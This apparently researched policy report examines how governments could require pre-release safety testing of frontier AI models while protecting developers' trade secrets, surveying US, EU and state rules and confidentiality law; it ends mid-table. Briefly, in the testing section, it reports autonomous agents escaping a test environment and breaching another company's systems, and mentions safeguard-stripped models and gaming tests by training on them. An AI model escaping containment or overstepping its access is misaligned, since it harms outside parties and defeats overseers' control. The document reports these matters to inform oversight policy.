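# Enforcing mandatory pre-release safety testing of frontier AI models when developers guard proprietary data

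## What pre-release testing requires and why developers hold information back

Pre-release safety testing means checking an AI model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its developer offers it to outside users. The tests concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Laws often define these by training compute, commonly more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them by performance and includes any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best.

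Developers test their own models, and the leading ones also let some outside evaluators, either government bodies or independent organisations, test them. The main government tester in the United States is a centre in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). As CAISI, it renegotiated its earlier testing agreements with developers and signed new ones. In May 2026 its parent agency, NIST, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Britain has a counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Much of this testing is done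 under voluntary agreements, though some governments have begun to legislate.

A government that wants to make pre-release safety tests compulsory faces a problem, because much of the information testers need is what developers most want to keep secret.

### What a test looks for

Some tests measure whether a model gives real help to someone who wants to build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Others measure its skill at cyberattacks, for example by having it look for software flaws or try to break into a practice network. A third group tests for loss of control, in which a model pursues goals its developer never intended or escapes supervision. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a real case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.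 Testers also attack the model's safeguards, which include its training to refuse harmful requests and the separate filters, called classifiers, that screen prompts and answers.

A capability test is usually a set of tasks that the tester runs many times and scores. A low score is hard to interpret. The model may be unable to do the task, or the tester may have failed to bring out the ability because the model refused, the prompt was poor or time was short. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls a missed danger a false negative, and much of what testers request is meant to rule out such errors. Better access also reduces false positives, where the tester judges a model to be more dangerous than it is.

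Even a perfect test at the point of release would miss some harms. The independent evaluation organisation METR points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that, before launch, thieves can steal a model, employees can misuse it, and it can misbehave during training or internal use. METR still thinks testing before release is probably necessary, but argues that developers' safety policies and outside evaluators, including METR itself, have focused on it too heavily.

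### What testers ask for, and what a rival could do with it

Nearly everything testers ask for can qualify as a trade secret. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) gives two general conditions: the firm must actually keep the information secret, and the information must have commercial value because it is secret. Weights, the numbers a model learns in training, clearly meet both conditions. Research ideas, business plans, and knowledge of which methods failed can also meet them.

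The least access testers request is black-box access, which lets them send inputs to the model and read its outputs. A rival with the same access before launch would learn what the model can do and could plan its own release around it. Hattingh notes that the mere fact that a developer has reached some capability can be a trade secret. A rival could also train its own model on the answers. Testers often want the model's raw reasoning too, the intermediate text it writes before answering, because it helps them tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it. That text would give a rival worked solutions to train on.

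Testers also need a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A "helpful-only" model has not been trained to refuse requests, so it shows testers what an attacker could get if every guardrail failed. NIST reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with such models. A helpful-only model would help a criminal a great deal, though it would teach a competitor little beyond what the normal product does. Charnock and colleagues describe how a malicious evaluator could use one to carry out a cyberattack.

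Testers may also ask to look inside. One step in are log-probabilities, the scores that show how likely the model considered each possible next word; with them a tester can estimate how often a behaviour would occur without sampling thousands of answers. From the same scores a skilled rival could work out parts of the model's size and design. White-box access goes further and opens up the internal computations or the weights. Whoever holds the weights can run or copy the model without paying for its training, so a leak here hands over the product itself. (How much of this a given test really needs is a separate matter.)

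A tester can use training data to see what a model may have learned, such as how much dangerous biology got past the filters. Rivals often want to know how a developer assembled the data more than they want the text itself. A competitor could copy the details that Charnock and colleagues list: the proportions of different kinds of data, the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, the methods for generating synthetic data, and the contractors who supply human-made examples.

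A developer's internal test results let an outsider check its own findings and see whether the company has reported only the favorable runs. The same results would show a rival where the model is weak and how the company builds the software around it to improve its performance. Full transcripts may also contain hazardous material, such as details about particular pathogens. Companies can share much less instead. OpenAI, for instance, gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, which was informative but included no data that METR could check.

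The last items on the list are records: incident logs, known weaknesses in the safeguards, accounts of how the company used its computing power, and notes of the meetings that led to a release. Brundage and colleagues want companies to show all of these to auditors, who check whether companies follow their own safety rules. A log of failures would help a competitor's sales staff, but it would help an attacker more because it shows which attacks have worked. Compute records could reveal how large the next model is and when to expect it.

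Developers do share much of this information when they choose the recipient. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave the two government bodies: models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, prototypes of safeguards, the design of its defences, documented vulnerabilities, detailed content rules and live classifier scores. UK AISI confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. So the objection to mandatory testing cannot be that outsiders must never see such information. Under a mandatory rule, the developer can no longer pick the tester, set the terms or withdraw.

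### How secrets get out

Publication is the most obvious way for proprietary information to reach rivals. If a law makes a developer publish its test methods, competitors can read them immediately, and nobody can make the information secret again. The usual remedy is to redact passages before publication, but this can leave little of the document. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new and very efficient testing procedure that any competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. That developer might redact the entire procedure and still comply with the transparency bills that four US states were considering in 2025.

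An evaluator who works for several developers, or who later takes a job at a rival, also carries know-how that no document search will find. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators could pass it on by accident, and Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. The best-known case involves a developer's own employee. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department in 2024 indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Because the charge was deliberate theft, the case is little evidence of how often honest evaluators disclose secrets by accident.

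Another risk is theft from whoever holds the copy. In the spring of 2026, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source software library, and used it to breach Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI companies with training data. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the breach exposed training methods behind leading models, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor. Weeks later, a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used information hackers had taken from Mercor to help guess the model's location.

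Neither leak came from an evaluator or a regulator. But a government office that held weights and internal reports from every leading developer would be a more valuable target than Mercor was, and one breach would expose every developer's secrets at once.

### Copying a model through its outputs

The remaining route, distillation, requires no break-in. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This gives its model some of the stronger model's skills without access to the weights.

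US agencies say this is happening on a large scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly reached the models through cloud providers, resellers, shared premium subscriptions and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". The agencies say the practice significantly shortens development and cuts its cost. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the data the company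 extracted.

The agencies themselves describe distillation as a legitimate research technique, but they accuse these companies of evading access limits and breaking the American firms' terms of use. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere. The advisory also dates DeepSeek's use of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before either model was released. But the Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents supports the advisory's broad claim. It also found Chinese entities using American models' output to train domestic rivals, in increasingly sophisticated ways.

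This evidence shows that rivals will go to considerable trouble just to get a model's outputs, so a developer has reason to care who gets early access. But the alleged campaigns used products that the developers were already selling, and a tester with an ordinary interface sees little that paying customers will not see a few weeks later. Developers have more reason to worry about sharing things they never sell, such as unprotected versions, raw reasoning and log-probabilities.

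Defences against distillation may also interfere with testing. The agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. An evaluator who tests a public model unannounced could look much like a distiller, and could then score answers that the developer had quietly degraded.

### What evaluators keep from developers

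Auditors also need to keep their tests secret from developers. A developer that has seen the test questions can train its model on them, or tune its filters to block those exact prompts, and the model will then pass without being any safer. This can happen without bad faith, because prompts sent through a company's servers can end up in later training data. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure testing environments to prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests, as well as the auditor from taking the developer's secrets.

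In national security work, the evaluator may have to withhold information too. When Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier to spot dangerous nuclear questions, the agency had to keep some information classified and the company had to protect its users' data, so they turned example prompts from the agency into hundreds of synthetic test cases. CAISI's agreements also allow for testing in classified settings. The developer then has to trust a result whose details it may never see, much as the public has to trust the developer's own redacted reports.

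### Why silence pays

Suppose that two equal firms, A and B, each decide whether to open their models and records fully to a tester. A firm that opens up loses 3 units through leaked know-how, staff time and delay. Opening up also makes a serious accident less likely, which is worth 2 units to each firm, because an accident at either one would frighten customers and bring restrictions on both. The public benefits too, but neither firm earns anything from that. These numbers are invented to illustrate the pattern of incentives.

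| | B discloses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 1, B gains 2 |
| A stays silent | A gains 2, B loses 1 | Both get 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 unit more by staying silent than by disclosing. B faces the same choice, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both stay silent and get nothing, although each would have gained 1 if both had disclosed.

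A government can change the result by reducing what firms lose by disclosing or by punishing silence. If the loss falls below 2 units, each firm discloses out of self-interest. For punishment to work, the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught) must exceed the 1 unit a firm gains by staying silent. If the authority catches one evader in ten, the fine must be more than 10 units.

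Now suppose that A's tests went badly, and that disclosure would also force a delay costing another 5 units. Silence then saves A 6 units, so the fine must exceed 60 at the same odds of detection. A fine just large enough to make a firm with good results disclose them would not persuade a firm with bad results, which most needs oversight.

Customers and regulators can't safely assume the worst of a firm that says nothing, because trade secrecy gives even a firm with excellent results a respectable reason to keep quiet. Hattingh adds that courts often settle what counts as a trade secret only after someone brings a dispute, so until then a firm has an incentive to redact anything it can argue is a trade secret. Even after a serious incident, outside investigators can face tight restrictions. In the case of the Hugging Face breach, Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers had six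 days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, that they could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Those terms might protect valuable secrets or an embarrassing record, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

The example is too bleak in one respect, because firms sometimes gain directly from being tested. Anthropic says that government testers found weaknesses in its classifiers, which it then fixed. Where the tester is trusted and the findings are useful, disclosure can benefit the firm overall. Compulsion matters in other cases, and a regime must meet three conditions to work there. The tester must see enough to recognise a dangerous model, or the 2 units of safety benefit will not appear. Rivals must learn nothing useful from the process, which reduces the 3 units of cost. Evasion must leave a firm worse off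 than compliance, even when the firm already knows its model has failed.

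## Which rules require testing or reporting before release

Lawmakers have written or proposed several kinds of legal duty for developers. Some require a developer to publish a report on its own tests, and others require it to hire an auditor. The most demanding would require it to give the model to a government body for testing before release. A developer can meet the reporting and audit requirements without any official testing its model. In the United States and the European Union, binding law still leaves routine testing to the developer.

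### The 2023 reporting duty and its repeal

The first American duty came from the White House. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, whose official text is the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its reporting rules drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry for the sake of national defence. They applied to companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mostly biological sequences. Such a company had to tell the Commerce Department what it was training, how it protected the weights, and what its red-team tests had found. (In a red-team test, people attack a model on purpose to find its flaws.)

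The company ran the tests itself, which falls well short of government testing, but officials had a right to the results, and no federal rule gives them that now. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but never finished it. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Congress had never voted on the reporting duty, so he could end it alone. The law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, interprets the repeal as a sign that the new administration wanted lighter regulation.

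### Federal testing in 2026 depends on consent

The federal government tests unreleased models only when developers volunteer them. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026, and older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI's own staff run the tests, so this is outside testing, but either side can end it. No statute requires testing above a compute threshold or by a set date, and a company can stop cooperating without breaking the law.

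A month later, on 2 June 2026, the president added a second channel, with a different tester and limited to cyber capabilities, through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs several agencies to build classified benchmarks of models' skill at cyber operations. The director of the NSA then decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is strong enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government to decide this while the model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property, and may work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

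Every step is optional for the developer, and the timing is looser than most summaries suggest. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a window of up to 30 days before planned release. The White House text counts back from the earlier date when the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, who may have it for some time before the public does. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer could offer the government two days and still comply with the order.

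*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, reports that an earlier draft gave officials a longer window of 90 days, and that the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over worries about American competitiveness. The final order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This limits what agencies can do with the order but does not bind Congress or a later order, and King & Spalding think the executive branch could still impose some kind of pre-launch review.

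The order left the practical terms to a framework that agencies had to design within 60 days, which Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) calculates as 1 August. The agencies finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. On 4 August, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and four other Senate Democrats complained to the administration in a letter. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, objects to "opaque standards" for judging a model's national security risk and to what it calls haphazard responses to recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

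The benchmarks need to stay secret, as any safety test does, but that reason seems to apply less to the rest of the framework, such as how long a review lasts or what protection a developer's weights receive. Because those terms are hidden, outsiders can't tell whether rival developers were treated the same, or whether a developer that says it followed the framework did so.

The latest federal arrangement is an accord that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary standards, including independent audits and protections against models getting into systems they should not reach. The accord had four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model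 safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that followed in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

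As Stan points out, the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could meet its commitment by signing a contract on 31 December, without having shown the auditor any documents. The deadlines also aren't tied to model releases, so a developer could launch its next model in the meantime.

Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders about voluntary commitments of this type. They welcomed recent promises of transparency but said that such promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits and safety standards set by the government. The December dates partly meet the request for auditors but make nothing mandatory.

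### What California, New York and Illinois require

In the United States, the binding laws on frontier models are state laws. California passed the first, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

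A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. A smaller developer's report contains basics such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far it used outside evaluators. The statute treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

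Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how the company sets risk thresholds, tests against them, and decides whether to release a model. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days.

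The law does not require anyone outside the company to test a model. The company must explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess its models, but a minimal arrangement can satisfy this requirement, and no regulator approves it. The company may also publish its report "concurrently" with the model, so the law guarantees the public and the state no time to read the report before release.

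Supporters of SB 53 see this as a deliberate first stage. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that because companies hold most of the expertise, the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. The disclosures then give legislators better information for later rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But checking the claims is harder than requiring disclosure, and Ziosi concedes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Until it does, the state will have little evidence to compare with a company's account of its own tests.

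The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's text, and those amendments removed the prohibition. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish a framework and transparency reports much like California's, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and file a statement of who owns them. Again, the law does not require anyone outside the company to test the model.

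Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, goes further than California's law. It has the same core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, but the consultancy ML Strategies describes it as the first state law to require annual audits by an independent third party. This closes one gap in California's law by having someone other than the developer examine the evidence. However, the annual audit does not have to happen before a release. A developer could release several models between audits, and the auditor would examine each one only after customers had been using it for months.

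### The European Union: binding tests that the developer runs

The EU's AI Act is the only law in force in either jurisdiction that directly requires developers to test their most capable models. It covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in that class. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the EU rules cover models that no American state law does. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable. The duties apply to any developer that offers such a model on the EU market, regardless of nationality.

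A developer must first notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. This duty can arise before the model is finished, because companies plan their computing budgets in advance and will often know early in training. Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate the model using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, carry out and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of models already on the market at that point have until August 2027 to comply.

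The Act is vague about what makes a good evaluation. The detail is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets its legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show compliance some other way.

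Under the code, a signatory must give the AI Office a model report by the time it places the model on the market. The report describes the evaluations, the remaining risks and the reasons for going ahead. A company acting in good faith may send a short interim version first and deliver the full report up to 15 working days later, so the office may see the complete evidence only after launch. The company must also use independent outside evaluators unless it can show that the model is similar to one already found safe enough, or it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

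Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access through an interface or by deeper technical means, including source code. It can do this to check a developer's compliance or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission uses this power to compel testing case by case, and no developer has to wait for an evaluation before launching a model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments intended mainly to delay the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The package did not drop the testing duties for general-purpose models.

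Britain has no equivalent statute, so UK AISI's testing remains voluntary.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft's requirements to publish frameworks and transparency reports closely track those in the state laws. The FRONTIER Act keeps these requirements and adds outside scrutiny as a developer gets bigger.

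Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A *large* frontier developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish and follow a framework, and hire a third party each year to audit whether it has done so. It must register with the department and send it summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A *very large* one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. It must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the department would license.

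A threshold based on spending can cover developers that one based on revenue would miss. California would treat a start-up that spent $1.5 billion on its models in three years and earned $60 million as a smaller developer, with no duty to publish a framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same start-up would be a large developer and would need an auditor.

The annual audit checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The IVO judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks. An IVO would report to the company and the government simultaneously, at least every six months, and would also cover models that the company uses only internally. Neither the audit nor the IVO's assessment has to happen before a particular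 launch.

Under the bill, giving a model to somebody mainly for evaluation does not count as "deploying" it, so early access for testers would not trigger the duty to publish a report. If a developer releases a model confidentially to selected customers for justified security reasons, it can withhold the public report but must send it to the Commerce Department by the day the release begins.

Two drafting details could leave gaps. A transparency report must list the risk assessments that a company carried out under its framework, but only large developers need to have one. A smaller frontier developer could apparently comply by publishing a report with no risk assessment in it. The bill also lets the department raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, even though officials must take account of improving algorithms. As algorithms improve, developers need less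 compute to reach a given level of capability, so they could eventually build a dangerous model using fewer than 10^26 operations. The department would have to go back to Congress to cover it.

The bill described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* includes no routine government test. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would depend on the IVO, the company's reports or other agencies to learn of the danger. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

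### The bills that would compel a government test

Two Senate bills include requirements that the House bill does not. One is S. 2938, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, it would require the Energy Department to start an evaluation programme within 90 days of enactment for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department requested for its evaluation, which could include code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system, including by giving others access to it or releasing it as open source, unless its developer had complied. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

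This is the strictest entry condition in any of the American bills, but the ban applies only to developers that refuse to take part. Under that wording, a developer that took part and got an alarming result would not have violated it.

Senator Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), introduced in July, would give the NSA access to every frontier model at least 21 days before it enters commerce. Developers would have to provide the weights and the software needed to run the model, with no exemption for trade secrets. The requirement applies only to models that enter commerce, so a developer would not have to share a model it used purely for its own research.

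The Warner bill defines a frontier model as one that performs highly, or that somebody could modify to perform highly, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new board at NIST would develop the tests for this. A definition based on capability doesn't go out of date when training becomes more efficient. But a developer needs to know 21 days before release whether its model is covered, and it may need the board's tests to find out. The bill gives the board 120 days to hold its first meeting but sets no deadline for the tests.

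King & Spalding call the result "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The NSA would share guidance, which the developer could ignore. The bill does not require developers to wait for the tests to finish before release, and it has no procedure for disputes over the results. If the agency needed 30 days to test a difficult model, a developer that had handed everything over on time could launch on day 21. Officials would still have the model and could continue testing it.

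A third Senate effort would have attached consequences to the government's findings. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that negotiators from both parties wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) had expected a bill within days. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The six companies signed the voluntary accord that same day.

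The other bills have not fared better. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". But Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled no action before the election and that President Trump had dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported on 1 October that a Republican objection had blocked Warner's AI safety bill in the Senate. In July, King & Spalding had judged his package unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

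### How the duties compare

| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Publish a report on the model | Hire an auditor | Submit to a government test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes, by launch | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, applies from January 2027 | Yes, by launch | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Yes | Yes, every year | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Only a summary of the training data; test records go to the Commission on request | No, though the voluntary code adds outside evaluators | Only if the Commission opens an evaluation |
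| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | No | No | Yes, while the developer agrees |
| June 2026 order | Voluntary | No | No | Yes, for cyber skills, while the developer agrees |
| September Accord | Voluntary | No | Yes, by 31 December 2026 | No |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending | Yes, by launch | Yes, for large developers; very large ones also need an IVO | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Pending | No | No | Yes, before deployment |
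| Warner bill (S. 5061) | Pending | No | No | Yes, weights to the NSA 21 days before release |

Every plain "yes" in the last column is for a voluntary arrangement or a pending bill. Among the laws in force, only the EU's lets officials insist on testing a model themselves, and the Commission must decide in each case whether to use that power.

China is the main exception elsewhere. Since 2023, it has required companies to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering certain generative AI services to the public. These rules show that a state can require review before release, but they mostly address political content and offer little guidance on how to test for weapons knowledge or loss of control without exposing a developer's secrets.

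## How the law protects secrets given to a regulator

Some of these rules make a developer publish information, while others make it give information to officials in confidence. Arguments about trade secrets often conflate the two, although the risks differ greatly. Publication ends a trade secret because any rival may then use it, whereas a confidential filing preserves the secret for as long as officials keep it. Senator Warner's bill would give the NSA a model's weights without making anything public, so the risk is theft or a leak. California's SB 53 does not give officials the weights, and developers worry instead about what competitors will learn from the published reports.

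### What officials must keep confidential

In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's trade secret without legal authority. An employee who does so faces up to a year in prison and loses the job, even if the head of the agency approved the disclosure. But the Act does not prohibit disclosures that Congress has authorised in another statute. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the U.S. Supreme Court majority wrote that the Act "is not a guarantee of confidentiality".

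Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but one of its exemptions covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Although the exemption only permits an agency to withhold records, the Trade Secrets Act generally requires it to withhold trade secrets.

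Article 78 of the EU's AI Act is more detailed. It requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, secure what they receive, and delete it once they no longer need it. Article 55, which contains the testing duties, extends this protection to everything officials obtain under that article.

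The FRONTIER Act, pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would leave most of the details to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days of enactment, this official would have to write rules for submitting reports securely, processing sensitive information and protecting trade secrets. Only staff with a specific need to know could see developers' incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use.

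The bill also exempts the IVOs' assessment reports from FOIA, so the department does not have to argue over whether each page contains a trade secret. The exemption does not cover incident reports, internal-risk summaries or the unredacted copies of developers' own reports, so the department would have to rely on FOIA's ordinary exemptions to withhold them. Unlike the EU's Act, the bill does not require officials to delete information they no longer need.

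### Theft and sharing

These rules restrain officials but don't stop hackers. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. The FRONTIER Act tells the Under Secretary to take "all necessary precautions" against unauthorised access to some reports, but sets no security standard. A developer that lost its secrets in a breach would have no obvious route to compensation. The bill also adds no penalty for deliberate leaks, whereas the pesticide law in the Monsanto case made wrongful disclosure a crime for government contractors as well as employees. One advantage of testing methods that leave the model with its developer is that the agency has no copy to lose.

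Sharing between agencies is a more routine risk. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who partly dissented in the Monsanto case, thought the Trade Secrets Act most likely did not restrict how agencies use secrets among themselves. If she was right, the Act might not stop a safety office from passing a developer's test results to a department that is negotiating to buy the model.

The FRONTIER Act would deliberately spread copies further, by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports, summaries of internal risks and IVO assessments. The Trade Secrets Act does not cover state employees, and the bill's FOIA exemption does not mention state records laws, which vary. The Massachusetts records law, as described in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (First Circuit, 2002), a case about tobacco ingredients, protected trade secrets that a company had submitted voluntarily, under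 a promise of confidentiality, to help officials develop policy. A report required by federal law would not fit that description, because it is not voluntary. The Under Secretary may write rules for sending reports to the states securely, but the bill does not say what a state must do to keep them secret afterwards.

### Monsanto and the government's promise

Whether a government may publish a company's secret depends largely on what it told the company before receiving it. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and Monsanto argued that publishing its data would be such a taking.

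Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data before it could register a pesticide for sale. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing these data. In 1978 Congress amended the law so that the EPA could publish most such data and rely on one company's data when judging a rival's application. Monsanto sued to stop both.

The justices first held that a trade secret is property to the extent that state law treats it as property, as Missouri's did. They then asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, which means roughly that it had spent money justifiably relying on the data staying secret. The answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

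| Date of submission | What the pesticide law provided at the time | Is publication a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about publishing safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA could not publish data that the company had marked as trade secrets, if the agency agreed that they were | Yes, unless the company receives adequate compensation |
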